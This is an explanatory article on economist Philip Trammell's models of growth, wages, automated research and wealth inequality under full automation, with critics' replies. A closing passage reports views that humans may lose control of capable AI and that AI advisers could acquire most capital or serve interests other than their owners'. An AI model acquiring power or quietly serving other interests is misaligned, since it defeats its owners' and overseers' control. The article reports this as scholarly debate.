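# Philip Trammell on economic growth, capital and inequality under transformative AI

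## Who Philip Trammell is and the economics his work relies on

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies what would happen to growth, wages and the ownership of wealth if machines could do nearly all the work people do now. He works at Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in artificial intelligence, and at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. His main writings on AI are a review of growth theory, written with the economist Anton Korinek, and an essay on inequality, "Capital in the 22nd Century", written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He has also studied when philanthropists should spend their money and whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe for humanity more likely.

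Nearly all of this work is theoretical. Trammell typically writes a small mathematical model of an economy, changes one assumption, such as how well a robot can substitute for a worker, and works out what follows. Most of his conclusions therefore hold only under certain conditions, which makes them easy to misquote.

### From Oxford to Epoch AI

Trammell earned undergraduate degrees in economics and mathematics at Brown University, then went to Oxford for a master's degree and a doctorate in economics. He won a thesis prize at each university, according to Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*, a short biography from the end of his Oxford years. During his doctorate he was affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as trammell, he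 wrote in those years that he knew slightly more about economic theory than about anything else.

The institute helps explain his unusual mix of topics. Growth economists do not usually include human extinction in their models, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) did in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which the institute published as a working paper. Trammell also researched what he calls patient philanthropy, which led to the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund (Forethought, *Philip Trammell*).

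"Patient" here means having a low discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which someone values later benefits less than present ones. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. At 5% a year, a benefit worth $1,000 that arrives in a century counts for less than $8 today. At 2% it counts for about $138, and at 0.1% about $905. A patient philanthropist is a donor with a rate near the bottom of that range, who cares about future beneficiaries nearly as much as present ones.

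*Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell, 2021) is an early philosophical paper unrelated to growth. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, or which rule for handling risk, needs a further rule for acting under that doubt. They may be unsure of that rule too, and so on without end. Trammell argues that the disagreement between rules can shrink to zero as this process continues. For example, a person might be split equally between two rules for valuing a gamble with even odds of 0 and 1. One rule takes the average, 1/2. The other, more cautious, goes halfway from the average to the worst outcome, which gives 1/4. Applying the same two rules to those two values gives 3/8 and 5/16, and repeated applications converge on 1/3. The proof needs some strong assumptions, including that every rule gives an answer on a common scale and that this answer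 lies strictly inside the range of disagreement. A rule that considers only the worst outcome violates the last assumption, and if it has even 1% credence at every level, the answer falls to the worst case. Trammell admits that he cannot fully rule out such rules.

After Oxford he became a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, working with its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, and with Chad Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford's business school. According to the lab's *Philip Trammell*, the questions he took up there included which trends should appear in national statistics at the start of a shift to full automation, whether any of them have, and how much the need to run experiments in sequence slows research.

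He has since written on both subjects at Epoch AI. On the second, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the assumption in standard growth models that research can go arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin. If AI systems take over research and the number of "researchers" explodes, progress may come to depend on how quickly we get better at dividing up the work. Trammell says the size of this bottleneck is an empirical question that hardly anyone has studied, and he does not predict that it will prevent an explosion in technology.

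In August 2026 Trammell and three colleagues published Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, which traces how the national accounts treat the income of the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia buys bare silicon from the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, has other firms package it abroad, and often sells the finished chips to server makers without bringing them into the United States. American statisticians therefore do not record the sale as an export of goods. They do not count it as an export of intellectual property either, because Nvidia sells a physical object. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's markup out of its own figures, so most of the value Nvidia adds appears in no country's GDP. The team estimates that US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than the official figures, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. That is a large error for anyone looking for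 early signs of AI in the growth statistics.

The author notes on his June and July 2026 pieces for Epoch AI list him as Head of Economics, while Epoch's undated staff page, *Phil Trammell*, lists him as a senior researcher. He also remains a Social Science Research Scholar at the Digital Economy Lab, according to Stanford's *Philip Anthony Webb Trammell*.

### Teaching the economics of transformative AI

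Epoch AI introduced its October 2025 interview with Trammell by noting that he had been thinking about economic theory and AI for more than five years, since long before the surge of interest in large language models. William Nordhaus, Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, all much more senior economists, had already written on the subject, and their papers are on his reading lists. Much of Trammell's contribution has been to bring scattered models together, first in the review with Korinek and then in a course.

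The course ran for two weeks at Stanford in August 2025, after an optional weekend of basic economics. Trammell organized it with Zach Mazlish, a doctoral student in economics at Oxford, and gave most of the lectures. Mazlish and guest lecturers, including Jones and Brynjolfsson, gave the rest. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the first week put AI into standard growth models, covering the automation of production, then the automation of research, then both together. The second week covered finance, AI safety, inequality, AI governance, and the trade-off between growth and the risk of extinction.

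Forty-eight students came, 32 of them doing or about to start doctorates in economics. The lab did not repeat the course in 2026, but it has put the slides and most of the recordings online, free for anyone to reuse, so the course may reach more people than the original class. The lab reports that the reviews were good, though students wanted a clearer link between the small effects of AI that economists can measure today and models of what might happen if AI advances a great deal. That is a fair criticism of the field as a whole, but economists were still trying to build that link, so the course could hardly have supplied it.

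### Capital, labor and who gets the income

Economists divide the inputs to production into labor (people's work) and capital, which Trammell uses to mean everything else productive, including machines, buildings, software and robots. The labor share is the fraction of total income paid as wages. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe it as the part of income that comes as interest on investments. A robot's earnings count toward the capital share even if it does the same work as a person.

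In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Nicholas Kaldor drew attention to two regularities that have shaped growth theory since. In industrialized countries, output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate, and the labor share has stayed fairly constant at about 60% of income. The labor share has fallen somewhat in several countries in recent decades, but not by enough to overturn the pattern. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek start from these two regularities and call AI transformative in the sense that it may end one or both.

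That depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, they are gross complements, and accumulating more of one lowers its share of income. If a delivery company has ten vans for every driver, nine vans sit idle, so nobody will pay much to rent another, and the driver has the bargaining power. When the elasticity is above one, capital and labor are gross substitutes, and accumulating more of one raises its share. For example, if the vans can drive themselves, the company can use all ten.

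A worked example shows how much this matters. Let output *Y* depend on capital *K* and labor *L* through a production function with a constant elasticity σ:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant *a* sets how much capital counts in production. If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labor share = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^ρ.

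Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labor with 60%, a ratio of two to three, and capital then grows tenfold while labor stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of ten, to 1/15, and capital's share falls to 1/16, or about 6%. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is one half, so the ratio grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68%. With an elasticity of exactly one, the shares do not change.

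| Elasticity | Capital share after | Output, as a multiple of its old level | Total wages, as a multiple of their old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The last column shows that wages rise in every row. They rise even where labor's share falls from 60% to 32%, because workers get a smaller share of a much larger total. A falling labor share therefore does not by itself mean falling pay. Owners of capital do not always gain, either. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much capital earns only about a quarter as much in total as the original stock did.

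The gap between the cases widens as capital grows. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, output can never exceed about 1.7 times its starting level, however many machines the economy accumulates, because there are too few people to work with them. When it is 2, output has no ceiling and eventually grows at about the same rate as capital.

Income shares don't directly measure inequality between people, since a worker may also own stock and a landlord may also have a job. Economists often measure that inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If everyone in the example earns the same wage and the richest tenth of the population own all the capital in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient for income is 0.9 times the capital share. It starts at 0.36, and the tenfold growth in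 capital lowers it to 0.06 if the elasticity is 0.5 and raises it to 0.61 if the elasticity is 2. Real ownership is not divided so neatly, but the direction of the effect is the same wherever capital is distributed more unequally than earning power.

Much of Trammell's work on AI depends on which of these cases holds, and history doesn't establish which one does. Capital per worker has multiplied since the nineteenth century while the shares have barely moved. An elasticity of one would explain this, but technology has also made each worker more productive. If that raised the effective supply of labor as fast as capital accumulated, the shares would have stayed constant at any elasticity.

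The elasticity can also change as machines change. In Forethought's podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell explains how full automation would make capital and labor gross substitutes even if they have been complements until now. By full automation he means a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, without labor. People might still work in such an economy, but production would not require them to.

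## What full automation would do to growth and wages

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek put the main economic models of automation into one notation, so that readers can see which assumption produces which result. The review began as a working paper in 2020, became an NBER paper in 2023, and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026 after a thorough revision in September 2025.

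In 2023 Trammell and Korinek called AI transformative if it might end either of Kaldor's regularities, and judged that sufficiently advanced AI would probably end both. In the revision, they define the term more narrowly, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. They remain confident about what would follow from automating production. They are less sure that automating research would cause an explosion by itself, and they think wages could rise or fall. They don't assign a probability to any of the scenarios.

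### Machines that build machines

Better machines are not enough for any of this. While capital and labor remain gross complements, more productive capital mostly raises the labor share. The question is whether machines can do without workers. In the simplest case they are perfect substitutes:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

Each of the *L* workers produces *B* and each of the *K* machines produces *A*, regardless of how many workers or machines there are. Output can include more machines, so *A* is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction *s* of what the machines earn, capital grows at the rate *sA*. It can keep growing at that rate without any new technology, because each extra machine adds as much output as the first. In today's economy, this kind of growth gradually stops because there are too few people to operate the extra machines.

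Suppose labor earns 60 and capital earns 40. A machine builds a quarter of another machine each year, and owners reinvest four-fifths of the proceeds, so capital grows 20% a year. After 20 years, capital earns about 1,534 and labor still earns 60. Labor's share has dropped from 60% to about 4%, although wages have not fallen. Total output has grown sixteenfold, and its growth rate has risen from 8% a year to 19%.

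If *A* also rises, the growth rate keeps rising. For example, the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to work on raising *A*, because once labor no longer limits production, improving machines pays better than improving workers' tools.

Owners might spend their gains instead of reinvesting them. In the standard model of saving, an investor's consumption grows at the rate (*A* − δ)/η, where *A* is the return, δ is the discount rate and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a return of 25%, a discount rate of 2% and η equal to 2, consumption grows 11.5% a year. Doubling the return raises that to 24%. So an ever-rising return brings ever-faster growth, unless η also rises steeply as people get richer.

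Full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough. A robot that costs $1 million a year cannot compete with a worker who costs $60,000, but if wages grow 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot will be cheaper after about 140 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually if machines able to do all work are possible at some price. They think new kinds of jobs would not prevent it, because a machine that matches every human ability could do those jobs too.

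They find one way to get rapid growth without a collapsing labor share. In this case, machines build other machines unaided, but consumer goods still require human work. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods were exactly one, labor would keep a fixed share of the income from those goods however much capital accumulated. With a lower elasticity, the shortage of labor would hold back consumption, and with a higher one, the labor share would fall. They set the case aside because it depends on an exact value.

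### Why wages could rise or fall

Wages were flat in the example because machines were perfect substitutes for people. If machines are gross but imperfect substitutes, extra machines raise wages. In the constant-elasticity model, when capital drives growth, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold and cuts the labor share from 60% to 6%. With an elasticity of 10, the same rise in output raises wages by a factor of only 1.6 and cuts the labor share to about 1%.

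Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investment catches up. If their skills differ, both groups gain from specializing. Total wages for the existing population rise, though workers who do what the newcomers do best may lose. This holds for any economy with two inputs where doubling both doubles output and additional capital brings diminishing returns.

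The result assumes that technology improves capital in general, but robots may improve while the tools that people use do not. Suppose one sector uses only robots, while in another people work with equipment and capital earns a third of the income. Investors will move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both. If robots become twice as productive, investors will move capital out of the human sector until the return there doubles too. That sector loses about 65% of its equipment, and its wages fall by 29%. The technology that helps workers would have to improve by 41% to make up the loss. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting.

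Natural resources could lower wages too. A common objection to explosive growth is that land, energy and minerals will run short. Trammell and Korinek agree that a resource in fixed supply would eventually halt growth if nothing could replace it, but they doubt this will happen soon. Resources earn less than 5% of income, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. They therefore assume that resources keep a fixed share of income and slow growth without stopping it.

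Under that assumption, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. With progress of 1% a year and a capital share of one third, as today, growth is 1.5%. If machines replace labor and resources receive 5% of income, capital's share rises to 95% and growth reaches 20%. Each round of growth adds capital, which produces another round 95% as large, so the 1% is multiplied by 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + …, which equals 20.

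The economy could take a long time to settle at that rate. With a constant saving rate, 5% depreciation and machines that start out no more productive than today's capital, growth in this model begins at about 2.4% and takes more than a century to reach 10%. A faster start requires machines that are cheap to copy from the beginning, or faster technological progress.

Moll and Imas (2026) also object mainly to the timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they expect AI's capabilities to explode but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), includes an extreme scenario in which, by 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth rises to 15% a year and the labor share falls from 60%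 to 45%. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Economists can therefore broadly accept the theory of full automation and still disagree severalfold about growth over the next decade.

The fixed resource changes the outlook for wages more than for growth. As machines multiply, each machine and each worker has less land and energy to work with. If all technological progress goes into capital, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20 when the resource share is 5%, or below 5 when it is 20%. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, wages fall toward zero.

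Wages might also rise for a long time and then drop. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each worker becomes more valuable as long as those tasks remain essential and capital is plentiful. This ends when no tasks are left for people. In a separate model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise, fall, and then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise a safe conclusion but not the low final level, because different formulas fit the same historical data but imply different wages once machines can do everything. Workers could therefore infer little about their pay after full automation from good wage growth before it.

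### Automating research

Up to here technology has improved at a pace fixed in advance. Trammell and Korinek then consider an economy in which machines do the research but production still needs people. They use a standard formula:

growth rate of technology ∝ *R*^λ / *A*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort. Lambda (λ) measures the returns to adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the same researchers advance half as fast once technology has doubled.

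Once machines do the research, research effort can grow with the economy's capital. As long as production needs people, capital and output grow in proportion to technology, so doubling technology doubles research effort. This speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but the doubling of technology also makes new ideas harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates toward infinity in a finite time, which economists call hyperbolic growth. A real economy would hit some other limit first. If λ is smaller, growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

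The outcome therefore depends on the ratio λ/β, which can be estimated from historical data by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the whole economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about 1/3. Another team got 3/5 by allowing for a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded, which would not happen with copies of one excellent AI. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, so the ratio for chips is about 5. In AI software, efficiency has roughly doubled each year, measured by the computing power needed for a given capability. The number of researchers has grown a little more slowly, so the ratio is above 1.

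The table shows what each ratio implies if λ is 1 and machines do all the research.

| Field | λ/β | Pace of progress after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 0.25 times as fast |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 3/5 | 0.63 times as fast |
| Break-even | 1 | unchanged |
| Computer chips | 5 | 1.74 times as fast |

Estimates for the whole economy suggest that automating research alone would not produce explosive growth. It might if progress in chips or software were enough to drive growth elsewhere, but the estimates for those fields are less reliable than they appear. Chipmakers may have benefited from discoveries in other industries, in which case a ratio of 5 overstates their own researchers' contribution. AI research may also need information that only real economic activity generates, such as records of how people do their jobs, and adding many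 virtual researchers would not by itself produce more of this information.

Even a ratio of 1/3 allows a large temporary acceleration. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

If machines also take over production, an explosion becomes much easier to get. Better technology then raises output, the extra output pays for more capital, and the capital raises output again. The condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

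λ/β > 1 − α,

where α is capital's share of income in production. With a capital share of one third, the ratio has to exceed 2/3. Once capital's share passes two-thirds, even the estimate of 1/3 is enough. If machines replace labor entirely and resources keep a 5% share, any ratio above 0.05 will do. Should resources prove harder to replace and their share climb, growth would stop accelerating when that share passed λ/β, which is one third on the lowest estimate. This is why Trammell and Korinek are more confident about full automation than about automated research on its own.

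Partial automation might be enough to make growth explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth explodes within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are automated by only 5%.

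All these calculations assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell rejects this assumption in his July 2026 report for Epoch AI. The historical estimates cannot test it because they give only the ratio of λ to β, not the size of either. His alternative model limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing up their work and combining the results.

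If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the earlier results hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate forever.

Trammell argues that even with far more chips, researchers could not run every experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and the choice depends on earlier results. Some steps in a training run must also wait for others. A million AI researchers would still have to avoid repeating each other's work, though Trammell expects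 them to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this test on a large scale, fast past progress in software is weaker evidence for an explosion than it seemed. The limit on how many agents help applies to research, however. If machines can also build machines, a steady rate of technological progress is enough to keep the growth rate of output rising.

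Economic incentives could also hold back research. An inventor profits only until someone invents something better. In some of the models Trammell and Korinek review, faster progress shortens that period so much that investment in research stops rising.

### Which of these conditions the evidence bears on

Trammell and Korinek found no sign of the transformation in economic data up to 2025. Capital and labor were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and other forces could easily explain the modest increases in capital's share. They add that this is only weak evidence against an explosion that begins in research, since in theory such an explosion would give little advance warning in the statistics.

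The growth figures are too low because they leave out most of what Nvidia adds. Epoch AI's correction would have raised the latest quarterly rate at the time from 1.5% to about 1.8%. The correction matters for judging whether growth has begun to accelerate, but even the corrected rate is ordinary by historical standards, and it is not evidence of whether machines can replace workers. A labor share calculated from incomes does not have this gap, because the income side of the national accounts records Nvidia's wages and profits.

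Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reports an estimate by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. But that output was less than 1% of US GDP. Rapid growth in such a small sector need not make the whole economy grow much faster, especially if the price of what it sells is falling fast.

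The most relevant figure for the condition that machines can build machines comes from Trammell's 2026 interview with Patel. A highly automated factory may employ few people, but people made its equipment, and other people made the equipment used to make it. When Trammell counts the labor and capital used by suppliers all the way down the chain, capital's share of American computer and electronic products is about 50% and has been very stable. If that industry were close to reproducing itself without workers, the share would be heading toward 100%.

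Economists disagree about whether the US labor share has fallen. The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the same interview, pointed to changes in accounting methods over the past few decades and cited a paper finding that the share has never fallen if the method stays the same. A real decline would be consistent with capital becoming a gross substitute for labor, but it could also have other causes. Any change so far is tiny compared with the fall toward zero that the models predict under full automation.

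A decline in the labor share would also be a poor guide to wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. When the labor share is above that level, further automation lowers it and raises wages.

Evidence on automated research has changed more quickly. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI developer Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams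 Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This is strong evidence that AI is already adding to research effort in software. It does not yet show whether λ exceeds β, because a burst of extra effort would speed up progress for a while even at a ratio of 1/3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. λ, β and Trammell's parallelization limit would determine whether it does. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, which counts somewhat against an early limit. A better test would be whether progress keeps getting faster as the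 models improve, without faster growth in computing power or staff.

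## Why he expects inequality to grow, and what he would do about it

If capital's share of income approaches 100%, people's incomes will depend almost entirely on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel examine how this would affect inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Rich people save more of their income than poor people and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy. They don't forecast when full automation will arrive.

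### Why the past was different

Few economists dispute that the rich save more, but they disagree about what happens when the rich all accumulate capital at once. As long as capital and labor are gross complements, the rich lower their own returns and raise wages by doing so. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert, who would earn less in total if they all dug wells until the desert became a swamp.

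Piketty's theory requires capital and labor to have been gross substitutes for centuries, and most of the evidence is against that. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input.

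Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now, but capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the anomaly disappears when he leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices. This is the best-supported part of the essay, but the evidence comes from economies where machines needed workers, so it cannot show what would happen if they didn't.

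### How the gap would compound

Under full automation, robots would stay useful as they multiplied, so capital accumulation would no longer correct itself. Income would first become distributed like wealth, which is much more unequal. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Rich and poor households hold different mixes of assets. If everyone held the same mix, the income figure would rise only to about 0.75. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of wealth is real estate, usually a modest home. Trammell and Patel think few assets are worse suited to an automated economy, since a house in the suburbs of Kansas City, for example, is no use for running a robot factory. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock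 and the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for stock ownership is therefore about 0.9, even before counting inequality within each group.

Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

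Small differences in saving would increase inequality further. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests three-quarters of the income and the other three-fifths, so their fortunes grow by 15% and 12% a year. After 50 years the first fortune is almost four times the size of the second, and after 200 years it is about 200 times the size. If both families reinvested everything, a gap of three percentage points in their returns would have a similar effect. The family that reinvested less would still be nearly 300 times richer after 50 years than at the start, so the problem is relative wealth.

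The rich may keep earning higher returns partly because some investments are closed to everyone else. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% at the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because firms' value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess.

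By June 2026 Trammell's view had softened. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he said that buying a share of the whole economy was already fairly easy, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon, and that AI could cut the cost of the disclosures required of listed companies. He guessed that access to investments would keep widening in the long run despite the recent reversal. This weakens the argument from unequal returns but not the argument from unequal saving, which was enough by itself in the example.

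Economists have questioned whether accumulation can continue. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, takes up the claims that labor's share will fall to zero and that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. One reply in the wider debate was that machines wear out, so the stock of capital must level off. That would happen if machines wore out faster than they could build replacements. Graphics chips lose about 30% of their value a year, according to one estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, so a machine economy that used them would have to reproduce itself quickly. If it did, the capital stock in the model could keep growing.

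Wealth would also change hands less often. Today many of the largest new fortunes go to founders who did not inherit wealth. Once AI systems can found and run companies, people can no longer get rich this way, and children's wealth depends on how much their parents own and what share they pass on. Because a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working, Trammell and Patel expect more families to tie up their money in trusts.

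The same logic applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how make their underused workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, a country with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich country would stay at roughly a tenth of its income per person. Oil and minerals would help only a little, since natural resources earn a small share of income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

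Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, sees a more hopeful possibility. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, poor countries might skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when it took up mobile banking faster than Germany. Trammell advises these countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, through a national fund or by subsidizing citizens' investments, and to keep educating people in case full automation comes slowly.

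### Would people keep paying for human work?

All of this assumes that labor's share of income collapses. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that it may fall but will remain substantial, because customers value the presence of a person in what Imas calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Starbucks, for example, tried using more automation and fewer workers in its cafes, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

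Imas expects AI to make other goods cheap, as tractors did with food, and people to spend the savings elsewhere. The shift in spending away from food cut farming's share of American workers from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. In the United States, the top fifth of households by income spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. When Imas and colleagues asked people to bid on art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for an AI-made print.

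Trammell takes this objection seriously. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows how a mild taste for human services could push labor's share toward 100%. One version of his model gives a person's satisfaction as

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of human services, and *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. Spending on each is proportional to its quantity times the value of one more unit. With *L* fixed at 1, the result depends on whether inventors keep raising *N* by coming up with new kinds of goods.

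| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labor share if *N* stays at 10 | Labor share if *N* rises in step with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have so much of the same goods that more would be nearly worthless to them, so they spend their money on one another's services. Trammell expects something closer to the right-hand column. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as other drinks multiplied.

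He adds that services provided by people take time. A rich passenger who prefers a driverless car would not take a human-driven one even if it were free, and the same could become true of many other services as the alternatives improve.

History supports Trammell on new goods, but every new good so far has needed human labor somewhere in its supply chain, so history is weak evidence of how much people will pay for a human when they have no practical need of one. Imas also thinks performers are the wrong comparison. A machine might do a doctor's paperwork and work out the diagnosis while patients still pay for a person to explain it and support them. Nobody has good data on how much they would pay, and Imas wants researchers to find out by offering people the same service with and without the human part. Trammell told Patel that a low labor share was his central prediction, but it could go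 either way.

The tastes of the richest people may matter more than average tastes. Someone who never tires of owning more machines will save more than someone who would rather hire a human therapist, and after long enough will own most of the wealth. The economy's spending would then mostly reflect that person's preferences. Imas points out that past tycoons did not accumulate wealth forever, since they spent money on libraries and eventually died. Trammell also notes that even if labor receives a sizable share of income, most of it might go to a few stars, which would do little for ordinary workers.

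### Would people still own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises but rejects several that it leaves unstated. These are that humans stay in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, remain the main owners of capital, and live under a legal system that respects property claims of any size. Mowshowitz thinks that all of these premises would probably fail in a world with such systems, and that the division of wealth among humans would then be a minor question.

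Even if the conditions held, Mowshowitz would worry less than Trammell and Patel do. He thinks people a thousand times richer than they are now would have little reason to mind someone else owning a galaxy, and that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable. But he does share the fear that great wealth turns into political power.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humanity could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, made a similar point in a comment on the essay. He expects AIs to end up owning most capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know which ones to buy before people did. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers invest on behalf of human owners, so people with the same budget get equally good advice. If so, the AIs' superior knowledge makes the human owners richer. Kulveit's outcome is more likely if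 AIs can hold property themselves, or if owners can no longer tell whose interests their advisers serve, and the essay contains no argument against it.

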